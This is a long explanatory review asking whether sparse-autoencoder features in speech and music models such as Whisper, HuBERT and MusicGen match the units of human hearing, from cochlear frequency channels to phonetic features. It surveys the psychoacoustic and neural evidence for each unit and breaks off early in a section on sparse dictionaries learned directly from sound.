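# Do dictionary learning features in audio models match the units of human hearing?

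## What is being compared with what?

Dictionary learning describes each item in a dataset as a sum of a few elements from a large set. In research on neural networks, the data are activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each of its layers. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns the elements, called features, from many examples of activations. Researchers developed the method mainly on language models, and since 2025 they have applied it to networks that transcribe speech, compress sound or generate music.

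The features found by dictionary learning are compared with the units of human hearing, which psychologists identified through listening experiments and neuroscientists through recordings from the auditory system. These units include frequency channels (bands of frequencies that the ear analyses together), pitch, and phonetic features such as voicing, which /b/ has and /p/ lacks.

### One vowel, two responses

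Suppose a researcher plays recorded sentences to a speech model and finds a feature that is active when the speaker says /ɑ/, the vowel in "father", and zero otherwise. A patient hears the same sentences during brain surgery, and an electrode records from a patch of auditory cortex that also responds to /ɑ/. Are the feature and the patch the same unit?

Both halves of the example have real counterparts. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) report network features that fire mostly on particular vowels. In *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex*, Leonard, Gwilliams and colleagues (2023) recorded from 685 neurons in the superior temporal gyrus, a brain region critical for speech, while eight surgical patients listened to sentences. Some neurons fired mainly for /ɑ/, /ʌ/ (as in "cup") and /ɔ/ (as in "caught"), others for /i/ and /ɪ/.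 The neurons responded to groups of sounds with shared acoustic and phonetic properties rather than to individual phonemes.

In *Vowel and formant representation in the human auditory speech cortex*, Oganian, Bhaya-Grossman and colleagues (2023) found that the response at single recording sites depended on the first two formants, the resonance frequencies of the vocal tract that distinguish one vowel from another. Vowel categories emerged only across the whole population of sites. The tuning also followed the spectrum of harmonic sounds in general, not just speech.

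So the sentences alone are not enough to show whether the imagined pair match. The researcher would also have to try /ʌ/ and a synthetic buzz with the same spectral peaks as /ɑ/, either of which might drive the cortical patch but leave the feature at zero. The two also differ in scale. An electrode on the surface of the cortex reflects the combined activity of thousands of neurons, as Leonard and colleagues point out, whereas a feature is a single number. It is therefore a strong claim that a single feature behaves like a single auditory unit. A much weaker claim is that some weighted mix of features reproduces the patch's response, which is far easier to achieve when there are thousands of features to weight.

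### How sound enters the models

The base model is the audio network whose activations the SAE learns from. What it can represent depends on its input and training objective, which differ a good deal among the main kinds of base model.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. Its input is a log-mel spectrogram, which a fixed calculation produces from the recording. The spectrogram gives the strength of the sound, on a logarithmic scale, in 80 frequency bands for 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart. The bands follow the mel scale, which is finer at low frequencies than at high ones. Engineers use this scale, according to *MusiConGen* (2024), to align the frequency axis better with human auditory perception. Two convolution layers (small filters that slide along the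 time axis) then halve the rate to one vector every 20 milliseconds, and a stack of transformer layers processes the sequence. Radford and colleagues trained the whole system on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, mostly to output the transcript.

HuBERT is a self-supervised speech model, which means it learns from speech without transcripts. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) fed it the raw waveform, which seven convolution layers reduce to one vector, or frame, every 20 milliseconds. They hid stretches of ten frames, or 200 milliseconds, and trained the network to predict a label for each hidden frame from the speech around it. A clustering algorithm produced the labels. In the first round, it sorted frames into 100 groups by their mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compact summary of the mel spectrum. In the second, it made 500 groups from the activations of the first-round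 network's sixth layer. They trained the base version on 960 hours of English audiobooks.

A neural audio codec instead compresses sound into a short code and rebuilds the sound from it. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) describes a codec called EnCodec, in which a convolutional encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors. A quantizer finds the entry nearest to each vector in a learned codebook, subtracts that entry from the vector, finds the entry nearest to the remainder in a second codebook, and so on. The decoder adds the chosen entries together and rebuilds the waveform from the sum. Training penalises differences between the original and rebuilt sound, in the waveform and in mel spectrograms at several time scales, and adds a penalty from networks that learn to tell the two apart. No part of the procedure is defined in terms of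 words, notes or instruments.

MusicGen generates music using such a codec. Copet, Kreuk and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Controllable Music Generation*, used a version of EnCodec that produces 50 frames per second, each with four code numbers (tokens) from codebooks of 2,048 entries. They trained a transformer on 20,000 hours of licensed music to predict the next tokens from the earlier ones. They staggered the four codebooks by one step each, so the network receives the tokens for a single 20-millisecond frame over four successive steps, which slightly blurs the position of a MusicGen feature in time.

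The mel scale influences all four models. It sets the frequency spacing of Whisper's input, shapes HuBERT's first round of labels, is used in EnCodec's training loss, and affects MusicGen through EnCodec. If a Whisper feature responded to a band about as wide as the ear's own, the match would be partly due to the engineers' choice of spectrogram. The same finding in HuBERT would be stronger evidence that the model had learned the match, because its filters start from the raw waveform and the mel scale influences them only through the labels.

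### Why not compare neurons directly?

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that most neurons in transformer models are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to a mixture of unrelated things, although the same layer can also contain neurons with a single clear meaning. This makes it harder to compare the network's own neurons directly with auditory units, which would otherwise be simpler than using a dictionary.

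The standard explanation is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ and have directions $w_1, w_2, \ldots$, the activation vector is

$$x = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \ldots$$

A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons. These features interfere with each other somewhat, but the interference is low when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

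Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon, so no single coordinate stood for any one feature. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and at about −0.81 on the two directions further away. Setting negative values to zero removes the −0.81 values, but the 0.31 values remain as noise.

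It is uncertain how far this carries over to large networks, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. They give a second reason to distrust single coordinates, which holds with or without superposition. Transformer layers read from and write to a running sum called the residual stream, and nothing in the architecture makes any of its axes special, so there is no reason to expect a coordinate to mean anything on its own. They also note that superposition closely resembles the population codes of neuroscience, in which many neurons jointly represent a quantity. The vowel categories of Oganian and colleagues look like an example of such a code, and if so, the right unit is hard to find in human hearing as well as in audio models.

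### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. In the form that Aparin and colleagues use, an encoder maps an activation vector $x$ to a longer vector $f(x)$ with one entry per feature, and a decoder maps it back:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are matrices of learned weights, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a rule that sets most entries to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $f(x)$ is its activation at that moment. Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction error small:

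$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

With more features than dimensions, an SAE could reach a low error by copying its input in some uninformative way, so it needs pressure towards sparsity. An older solution adds a penalty on the sum of all activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, object that the penalty also shrinks the activations that ought to stay large. They prefer the top-k rule, which goes back to Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*. With $z$ for the encoder's output before the cut,

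$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } z \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A plain top-k rule gives every frame the same number of features, whether the frame contains a full orchestra or near silence. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduces a rule that keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ vectors, so $k$ becomes the average number per frame and a complicated frame can use more than $k$ features.

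### The AudioSAE dictionaries

Aparin and colleagues trained the dictionaries this report discusses most. They concentrated on HuBERT-base and Whisper-small, whose encoders both have 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and trained a separate SAE on every layer. Each dictionary has 6,144 features, eight times the width of the layer, and the batch rule keeps an average of 50 per frame, or 0.8 per cent. The two models together have 24 dictionaries and about 147,000 features, so there are many features to search for one that resembles a given neuron.

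Each SAE trained for 200,000 steps of 2,500 vectors. At 50 vectors per second of sound, this is just under 2,800 hours of audio, roughly 40 per cent speech, 45 per cent music and 15 per cent other sounds. This mixture is broader than HuBERT-base's own training data, so the HuBERT-base dictionaries partly describe how a network trained only on audiobooks responds to sounds such as guitars and alarms.

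Whether a feature counts as "active" depends on the rule for discarding small values. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* replaces the batch rule after training with a fixed threshold. Aparin and colleagues instead kept the 50 × $n$ largest values within each clip of $n$ frames, at least when they measured how stable their features are. Under their rule, whether a weak response to a vowel counts as active depends partly on what else the clip contains.

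They also tried EnCodec and dropped it. An SAE on the final layer of its encoder had about as many working features as the layer has dimensions, which they took as a sign that the representation was not sparse enough. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which did train SAEs on the compressed codes of audio autoencoders, also describes audio as inherently dense compared with text. Sparsity may therefore fail close to the waveform, where one would first look for frequency channels.

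In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) trained top-k SAEs on five layers each of a small and a large MusicGen model. Their dictionaries were 4 or 32 times as wide as the layer, with up to 65,536 features, and $k$ was 32 or 100.

### Why hearing is a useful test

Researchers choose these widths and values of $k$. Aparin and colleagues compared widths of 8 and 32 times and five values of $k$ from 25 to 200, and chose a compromise between reconstruction error, sparsity and the number of features that never fire. None of these criteria measures whether the features are natural units. In the extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still be "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

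Judging whether features are natural units requires an outside standard, which is hard to find for language models. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment, and checked how well the best single feature predicted each answer. They conceded that this test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. The alternative is to describe a feature after looking at what activates it, but such descriptions can easily be too broad. They cite a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", where an explanation covering every "stop" still received a high score.

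Hearing researchers compiled their list of units without audio models in mind. They infer frequency channels from what listeners can and cannot detect, and they identify vowel-sensitive neurons from the neurons' spikes. From both kinds of evidence, a researcher can write down how a matching feature should respond to sounds not yet played to the model, before looking at any features.

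## Which units of hearing are well established?

High and low frequencies vibrate different places along the cochlea, a coiled tube in the inner ear. The auditory nerve carries signals from each place towards the midbrain and then the auditory cortex, in the temporal lobe. Researchers have proposed units of hearing at every stage of this route, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. There is little doubt that the ear splits sound into frequency channels, while psychologists still disagree about whether listeners use phonemes at all.

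### Frequency channels

A faint tone becomes inaudible when a noise contains frequencies close to it, but noise at distant frequencies has little effect. *Characterizing Suprathreshold Auditory Function* sets out the usual explanation, the power spectrum model. In this model, each place on the cochlea acts as a filter, and a listener detects the tone through the filter with the highest ratio of tone to noise. Only the noise that passes through this filter makes the tone harder to hear.

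This makes it possible to measure the filter from listening tests alone. The experimenter puts the tone in the middle of a gap, or notch, in the spectrum of the noise and varies the width of the notch. If the filter is narrow, even a small notch keeps out most of the noise, which then has to be much more intense to hide the tone. Oxenham and Shera (2003), in *Estimates of Human Cochlear Tuning at Low Levels*, describe the curves that researchers fit to such thresholds. In the simplest version, the response on either side of the filter's centre is

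$$W(g) = (1 + pg)\,e^{-pg}$$

where $g$ is the distance from the centre frequency, as a fraction of that frequency, and $p$ sets how steeply the response falls. The usual summary of the filter's width is its equivalent rectangular bandwidth (ERB). This is the width of an idealised filter with vertical sides that has the same peak response and lets through the same total noise power. For the curve above, it equals $4/p$ times the centre frequency.

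Oxenham and Shera quote the standard formula for the ERB, which Glasberg and Moore published in 1990. With $f$ in kilohertz and the result in hertz,

$$\text{ERB} = 24.7\,(4.37f + 1)$$

At three frequencies this gives

$$\begin{aligned} 100\text{ Hz:}\quad & 24.7 \times 1.437 \approx 35\text{ Hz} \\ 1\text{ kHz:}\quad & 24.7 \times 5.37 \approx 133\text{ Hz} \\ 4\text{ kHz:}\quad & 24.7 \times 18.48 \approx 456\text{ Hz} \end{aligned}$$

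The channels get wider in hertz as frequency rises, but narrower relative to their centre frequency, from 35 per cent of it at 100 Hz to 11 per cent at 4 kHz. At 1 kHz, a width of 133 Hz corresponds to a $p$ of about 30. A notch that extends 100 Hz either side of the tone then reduces the noise power in the filter by a factor of $(1 + pg/2)\,e^{-pg}$, to about 12 per cent of its value without the notch. The noise would have to be about 9 decibels more intense than without the notch to hide the same tone.

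The formula holds from about 50 to 15,000 Hz, according to *Treatment Tone Spacing and Acute Effects of Acoustic Coordinated Reset Stimulation*. About 37 ERBs laid edge to edge would cover that range. This number measures resolution and doesn't count separate parts, since a filter can be centred on any frequency and neighbouring filters overlap.

The standard filter widths may be too large, because when noise and tone sound together, the noise can also suppress the ear's response to the tone. Oxenham and Shera avoided this by playing the tone 5 milliseconds after the noise stopped, a method called forward masking. In eight listeners, they found ERBs of roughly 100 Hz at 1 kHz and 400 Hz at 8 kHz, compared with 133 and 888 Hz from the standard formula.

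Electrical recordings support the narrower filters. In *High-resolution frequency tuning but not temporal coding in the human cochlea*, Verschooten, Desloovere and Joris (2018) passed a needle electrode through volunteers' eardrums and recorded the auditory nerve's summed response to tones that followed notched noise. In the nine people who gave usable tuning data, tuning was about 1.6 times as sharp as in cats and chinchillas and 1.3 times as sharp as in macaques. Nobody can record from single nerve fibres in humans, so they estimated the fibres' tuning with a conversion based on animals, for which both kinds of recording exist. The result was close to earlier estimates from listening experiments. The claim that human tuning is unusually sharp was controversial for years, but *How Exceptional Is the Ear?* now calls it "reasonably well-established", at least compared with common laboratory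 animals.

Frequency channels therefore have the best support of any unit discussed here, and the behavioural and physiological evidence for them agrees. Their width is less certain, and at high frequencies two credible methods give estimates that differ by a factor of two.

### Receptive fields in the midbrain and cortex

Further along the route, neurons respond to patterns that extend over time as well as frequency. Researchers describe such a neuron by its spectrotemporal receptive field (STRF), a grid of weights that predicts its response from the recent spectrogram:

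$$\hat{r}(t) = \sum_{f}\sum_{\tau} h(f,\tau)\, s(f, t-\tau)$$

Here $s(f, t-\tau)$ is the strength of the sound at frequency $f$, $\tau$ before time $t$, and $h(f,\tau)$ is the neuron's weight for that frequency and delay. Suppose a neuron has a positive weight at 1 kHz and 20 milliseconds, and an equal negative weight at 1 kHz and 40 milliseconds. It will respond when a 1 kHz tone begins and stop responding if the tone continues, because the two weights then cancel.

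An STRF also shows which modulations drive the neuron. Temporal modulation is how fast the sound in a frequency band gets louder and softer, measured in hertz. Spectral modulation is how closely the peaks of the spectrum are spaced, measured in cycles per octave. A drum roll has fast temporal modulation, and a sustained violin note has fine spectral modulation because its harmonics are closely spaced.

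The single-neuron evidence from the midbrain comes largely from cats. Chen, Rodriguez and colleagues (2012), in *Spectrotemporal sound preferences of neighboring inferior colliculus neurons*, recorded from nearby neurons in the inferior colliculus, the main auditory centre of the midbrain. Neighbours had similar STRFs and were most alike in the frequency they responded to best. *Idealized Computational Models for Auditory Receptive Fields* cites measurements showing that about 60 per cent of neurons in the cat's inferior colliculus have separable STRFs, in which the grid is a frequency profile multiplied by a time profile. The other neurons have slanted STRFs, which suit rising or falling glides, or STRFs with several separate regions. Few of the cat's neurons are tuned to modulation that is both fast in time and fine in frequency. *A hierarchical sparse coding model predicts acoustic feature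 encoding* reproduced this scarcity with a network trained on sound.

In humans, *Functional characterization of human Heschl's gyrus in response to natural speech* reports STRFs from 132 electrode sites in and around Heschl's gyrus, which contains primary auditory cortex, recorded while patients listened to stories. Best frequency and best temporal modulation both changed with position along the gyrus (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46), but these trends are too weak for position alone to predict a particular site's tuning well. *Encoding of Natural Sounds at Multiple Spectral and Temporal Resolutions* used imaging and found a trade-off similar to the one in cats. Regions behind and to the side of Heschl's gyrus encoded fast changes and coarse spectra, while regions along the gyrus and in front of it encoded slow changes and fine spectra.

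How far one can trust an STRF as a fixed property of a neuron or site depends on where the recording was made. Hamilton, Oganian and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and distributed encoding of speech across human auditory cortex*, played pure tones and sentences to nine patients with a total of 636 electrode sites. Frequency tuning measured with tones was much the same as tuning measured with speech in the core auditory areas, but the two could be very different in the superior temporal gyrus.

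Leonard and colleagues' recordings from single neurons in that gyrus show why. On average, the neurons' STRFs covered about four octaves and had nearly eight spectral peaks. For most of the neurons, a deep network predicted the firing better than the linear STRF did. In some neurons the strength of the tuning varied with the preceding sound, and in others its shape did. An STRF measured there summarises how a neuron responded to one set of sounds, and the neuron may well respond differently to another.

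### Pitch

A note with a pitch of 200 Hz usually contains energy at 200, 400, 600 Hz and so on. Listeners still hear a pitch of 200 Hz without the 200 Hz component. This easily demonstrated effect, called the missing fundamental, shows that pitch is not simply the lowest frequency present.

The effect also depends on the frequency channels. *The harmonic organization of auditory cortex* reports that the human ear separates, or resolves, only the first five to eight harmonics. The ERB formula gives a similar limit for the 200 Hz note, whose harmonics are 200 Hz apart. The channel at the eighth harmonic, 1,600 Hz, is 197 Hz wide, and each channel above it contains more than one harmonic. For these higher harmonics, the ear has to rely on the repetition rate of the combined waveform, which gives a weaker pitch.

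The best evidence for neurons that represent pitch comes from marmosets, small monkeys that hear roughly the same range of frequencies as people. *The neuronal representation of pitch in primate auditory cortex* (Bendor and Wang, 2005) sets two conditions for calling a neuron pitch-selective. The neuron must respond to both a pure tone and a missing-fundamental sound of similar pitch, and it must not respond to any of that sound's harmonics played alone. One neuron responded best to tones at 182 Hz and also fired to combinations of higher harmonics of 182 Hz, though none of those harmonics had any effect alone.

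In three animals, 53 neurons met the conditions, and 51 of them were in a small region at the edge of primary auditory cortex, where they made up 39 per cent of the tone-responsive neurons. The selective neurons generally fired less when the experimenters made a train of clicks irregular, which weakens its pitch for human listeners.

The neurons might have been responding to distortion in the cochlea, which can create a real vibration at the missing frequency. Bendor and Wang therefore played the harmonics at low levels, where the distortion should be too weak to matter. For 20 of the neurons, they also added noise around the missing fundamental to mask any distortion, and all 20 still responded.

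The human evidence is more recent and less clear. Berger, Gander and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution of multiunit pitch responses recorded intracranially from human auditory cortex*, recorded spikes from electrodes along Heschl's gyrus in seven epilepsy patients. They could not isolate single neurons, so each recording mixes the spikes of several. One of their sounds was noise added repeatedly to a delayed copy of itself, which produces a pitch that gets stronger with each repetition. They found 26 clusters of spikes that responded to this pitch, and firing rose as the pitch grew stronger. But the clusters' firing also rose at the onset of plain noise, by about 15 spikes per second on average, compared with 23 for the strongest pitch. Pitch responses occurred all along the gyrus, not only in a region like the one in the marmosets.

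The review *Cortical encoding of pitch* concludes that neurons sensitive to a sound's repetition rate exist throughout auditory cortex, that many also carry other information, and that they include clusters of more selective neurons. Evidence from animals may not apply exactly to humans, though. *Across-species differences in pitch perception are consistent with differences in cochlear filtering* compared humans with ferrets, whose cochlear filters are broader at low frequencies and therefore separate fewer harmonics. Bendor and Wang likewise expect that marmosets cannot resolve some harmonics that people can. Pitch is well established as something people hear, but it is unsettled whether the human brain has dedicated pitch neurons like the marmoset's.

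### Timbre

Timbre is what distinguishes an oboe from a piano when both play the same note equally loudly. Psychologists study it by asking listeners to rate how dissimilar the two notes in each pair sound. A statistical method called multidimensional scaling then places the notes on a map whose distances approximate the ratings. For instrument notes, one direction on the map usually corresponds to brightness, which depends on how much of the note's energy lies at high frequencies. Another direction usually corresponds to how abruptly the note begins.

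These two dimensions recur often enough to be useful, but further ones depend more on the choice of sounds. Rotating a map also leaves every distance unchanged, so the ratings cannot determine which directions are the natural axes unless the analysis adds an assumption, for example about how listeners differ from one another. Because ratings are evidence about judgement, they do not show whether any group of neurons represents brightness separately from everything else.

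### Phonetic features

Hamilton and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the cortex processes speech in successive stages, combining frequency channels into pitch and vowels, and those into words. Part of the superior temporal gyrus responded to the start of a sentence as early as primary auditory cortex did. Electrically stimulating primary cortex made patients hear sounds that were not there but did not interfere with their perception of speech, whereas stimulating the superior temporal gyrus did interfere with it. The units of speech may therefore not be assembled from the outputs of primary cortex at all.

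*Phonetic Feature Encoding in Human Superior Temporal Gyrus* (Mesgarani et al., 2014) is the most influential study of what those units are. Six epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain listened to 500 sentences spoken by 400 people. For each electrode and each of 33 English phonemes, the researchers counted how many other phonemes produced a reliably different response. An electrode that responded only to /b/ would score 32 for /b/. One that responded equally to all six plosives (/p/, /t/, /k/, /b/, /d/ and /g/) and to nothing else would score at most 27 for each, because its response to one plosive would not differ from its response to the other five.

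Most electrodes responded to groups of phonemes with a shared property, such as plosives, nasals (/m/ and /n/), or fricatives like /s/ and /z/. An algorithm that sorted the electrodes by similarity grouped them more by how a speaker makes the sounds than by where in the mouth the speaker makes them.

These groups are the phonetic features of linguistics, but the cortex may derive them from acoustics. Mesgarani and colleagues found that the average STRFs of the electrode groups correlated at 0.67 with the average spectrograms of the corresponding phoneme groups. Electrodes that responded to fricatives, for example, were tuned to high frequencies, where /s/ has its energy. Sensitivity to acoustic properties such as duration was also similar for plosives and fricatives. "Fricative" may therefore be a convenient name for a combination of acoustic cues. This would fit Oganian and colleagues' finding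 that vowel-sensitive sites also respond to harmonic non-speech sounds.

The neural response to voicing looks less like a simple acoustic filter. /b/ and /p/ differ mainly in voice-onset time, the delay between the lips opening and the vocal folds starting to vibrate. This delay varies continuously, but Mesgarani and colleagues found that some electrodes responded to plosives with short delays and others mainly to plosives with long ones, and the responses did not change in proportion to the delay. *Transformation of a temporal speech cue to a spatial neural code* later identified 49 electrodes with this sensitivity in seven patients.

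A surface electrode that responded to a group of phonemes might have been averaging over cells that each responded to only one. Leonard and colleagues found single neurons that also responded to groups, which rules this out as a general explanation, but their recordings raised a different problem. The researchers described each sentence by 44 properties, including phonetic features, pitch relative to the speaker's usual voice, loudness changes, and how predictable each sound was. They then removed one class of properties at a time from an encoding model, a regression that predicts a neuron's firing from these properties, and measured how much worse the predictions became.

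The dominant class was pitch at four of the nine recording sites, phonetic features at another four, and the start of speech after silence at one. It accounted for 25 to 62 per cent of the variance that the researchers could assign to a single class, and every site also had neurons tuned to something else. In primary auditory cortex, by contrast, neurons in the same vertical column mostly respond best to the same frequency.

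The correlation between predicted and actual firing averaged 0.18 and reached 0.55 at best. The randomness of spikes explains part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation, but properties not included among the 44 could also explain much of it.

### Six components of auditory cortex

All the units so far started with an idea of what to look for. Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott (2015), in *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition*, tried to do without one. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to measure the responses of ten people to 165 everyday sounds, from a flushing toilet to a pop song. Their measurements covered 11,065 voxels, small blocks of tissue with hundreds of thousands of neurons each. They arranged the data in a matrix $D$, with a row for each sound and a column for each voxel, and approximated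 it as a product:

$$D \approx R\,W$$

Each column of $R$ is a component, meaning a profile of responses to the 165 sounds. $W$ gives the amount of each component in each voxel. Six components explained more than 80 per cent of the variance that was repeatable across scans.

Of the six components, one responded to low frequencies, one to high frequencies, one to rapid changes across a broad spectrum, and one to sounds with a pitch. Acoustic measurements explained between 67 and 86 per cent of the variance in these four. The fifth component responded to speech, at least as strongly in foreign languages as in English, although the listeners were native English speakers. The sixth responded to music. Listeners had classified 28 of the 30 sounds that produced its strongest responses as music, and the other two were wind chimes and a ringtone.

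The researchers then cut speech and music into short pieces and shuffled them, which preserves the local sound but destroys longer patterns. The speech component responded less to shuffled speech and the music component less to shuffled music, while the four acoustic components barely changed. This is good evidence because the components came from the first set of sounds and the prediction was about new ones.

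The count of six components reflects the resolution and noise of fMRI and the choice of sounds, and Norman-Haignere and colleagues warn that it is not the number of units in auditory cortex. Mesgarani's recordings from electrodes that respond to plosives or nasals suggest that finer measurements could well split the speech component into many parts.

### Are phonemes units of perception?

Linguists need phonemes to describe languages, but a listener's brain may recognise "bad" without first identifying a /b/. The psycholinguist Arthur Samuel argued in 2020 that his field had adopted units such as the phoneme and the syllable from linguistics without good evidence that listeners use them in perception. Defenders of the phoneme think listeners need abstract units of about this size, because people recognise a consonant as the same even though its sound changes from one context to the next.

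Brain recordings give some evidence that the brain sorts speech sounds into categories. In *Categorical speech representation in human superior temporal gyrus*, Chang and colleagues played sounds that changed in small steps from one speech sound to another. Listeners heard distinct categories instead of a gradual change, and responses in the posterior superior temporal gyrus showed the same abrupt shifts. But the two end sounds in such a series often differ in a single phonetic feature, as /b/ and /p/ do, and then a categorical response to the feature would look the same as one to the phoneme.

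Mesgarani and colleagues prefer features because features are more nearly universal across languages, do not require exact boundaries between sounds, and better accommodate the way neighbouring speech sounds overlap in time. There is also a little evidence for syllables. *Lateralization and Time-Course of Cortical Phonological Representations during Syllable Production* looked for electrodes that encoded consonants, vowels or syllables significantly better than the alternatives. In the left posterior superior temporal gyrus, half of those electrodes encoded syllables best. However, the patients were speaking, so this may be only weak evidence about listening.

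Recordings of this kind seem unlikely to settle the matter. A phoneme is a bundle of features, and /b/ is the only English sound that is voiced, a plosive, and made with the lips, so a population of neurons that represents all three features also contains enough information to identify /b/. Edward Chang, who co-wrote the 2014 study, made a similar point in Medical Xpress' *New study reveals how the brain recognizes speech sounds* (2014), describing the phoneme as emerging from a combination of feature responses. *Relating dynamic brain states to dynamic machine states* also found that phonetic features fit activity in superior temporal cortex, using recordings separate from Mesgarani's, but acknowledges that feature and phoneme descriptions correspond closely.

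An analyst can decode phonemes from the activity of a neural population, but this does not show that the rest of the brain decodes them too. Phonetic features are therefore the better-supported description of what single sites and neurons respond to, and the phoneme remains a plausible but unproven unit of perception.

### Does mixed tuning undermine the idea of units?

If neurons with different tuning lie side by side, and some respond to several properties at once, perhaps "unit" is the wrong word for anything in the cortex. Leonard and colleagues conclude that the sites they recorded are not entirely modular. But they also found that each neuron's tuning was sparse, with most of the 44 properties playing little part, and that much of the mixing was between neurons rather than within them.

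Norman-Haignere and colleagues found a unit that mixing had hidden, the music component. Even in the voxels most closely associated with it, this component made up only about half of the total weight, and the pitch component supplied another fifth. A researcher looking at one voxel at a time would have found only a weak preference for music. The selectivity became clear once the analysis separated the overlapping components.

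That rescue has a price, because the data do not determine the components by themselves. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$R\,W = (R\,A)\,(A^{-1}W)$$

so a different set of components, $RA$, fits the measurements exactly as well. This is the same ambiguity as the rotation of a timbre map. To choose one set, Norman-Haignere and colleagues assumed that the weights of each component across voxels do not follow a bell curve. The weights they found in separate data were indeed skewed and sparse, which supports the assumption, and the shuffling experiment supports the speech and music components in particular.

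They also point out that their method is closely related to sparse coding, a form of dictionary learning. The six components are therefore a less independent standard for this report than the frequency channels. If an SAE found a similar music feature, the agreement might be partly due to the similarity between the two methods.

Units can still exist where tuning is mixed, but the word "unit" then has a different meaning. A unit in the cochlea is a filter at a particular place, while a unit in the superior temporal gyrus is a property that explains a good part of the responses at many places, none of which is tuned only to that property. In the table, "firm" means that more than one method supports the unit in humans.

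| Unit | Level | Main evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency channel | Cochlea and auditory nerve | Masking experiments; nerve recordings by Verschooten and colleagues | Firm, but estimates of width differ by up to a factor of two at high frequencies |
| STRF and modulation tuning | Midbrain and auditory cortex | Single neurons in cats; electrodes and imaging in humans | Firm as a general kind of tuning; outside core areas, a particular STRF depends on the sounds used |
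| Pitch as heard | Perception | The missing fundamental | Firm |
| Pitch-selective neuron | Auditory cortex | Single neurons in marmosets (Bendor and Wang); pooled spikes in patients (Berger and colleagues) | Good in marmosets, unsettled in humans |
| Timbre dimension | Perception | Similarity ratings | Fair for brightness and abruptness of onset, weak for others |
| Phonetic feature | Superior temporal gyrus | Surface electrodes (Mesgarani and colleagues); single neurons (Leonard and colleagues) | Firm for groups of similar sounds; the groups may be acoustic in origin |
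| Phoneme or syllable | Perception of speech | Categorical perception; information in neural populations | Disputed |
| Speech and music components | Cortex outside the primary area | fMRI decomposition and shuffled sounds (Norman-Haignere and colleagues) | Fair; the total number of components is unknown |

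## Did sparse dictionaries learned from sound reproduce auditory neurons?

Neuroscientists compared learned dictionaries with auditory neurons two decades before anyone trained an SAE on an audio model. They learned the dictionaries directly from sound, using either raw waveforms or spectrograms, rather than from a model's activations.

This research started from the efficient coding hypothesis, the idea that evolution and development have adapted early sensory neurons to represent the sounds around an animal with as little redundancy as possible. Natural sounds are redundant because one part of a signal is often predictable from the rest (Schwartz and Simoncelli, 2001). For example, a vowel sung at 200 Hz repeats every 5 milliseconds, so each cycle is largely predictable from the one before, and a nervous system that encoded every cycle from scratch would waste effort. One way to reduce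 redundancy is to use a sparse code, in which only a few neurons are active at a time.

A researcher can calculate an efficient dictionary for a set of recordings and then check whether its elements resemble auditory neurons. No neural data go into the calculation, so any resemblance has to come from the sounds and the method's assumptions.

### Filters for short pieces of sound

In 2002, Michael Lewicki used independent component analysis (ICA) to predict the tuning of the auditory nerve. ICA treats each short piece of sound $x$ as a mixture of hidden sources and looks for a matrix of filters $W$ whose outputs

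$$y = Wx$$

are as statistically independent of one another as possible. In the version used here, it also assumes that each output is close to zero most of the time, which makes it a near relative of sparse coding. Stilp and Assgari (2015), in *Languages across the world are efficiently coded by the auditory system*, later repeated the analysis with pieces of 8 milliseconds. At 16,000 samples per second, each piece has 128 samples, and ICA finds the same number of filters.

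Lewicki's filters depended on the type of sound. Animal calls produced filters like those of a Fourier transform, which all last for the whole piece of sound and have the same bandwidth in hertz. These long filters suit sustained tones. Environmental sounds, such as snapping twigs, produced filters like those of a wavelet transform, which are shorter at high frequencies and have bandwidths proportional to frequency. The shorter filters suit abrupt sounds such as a crack.

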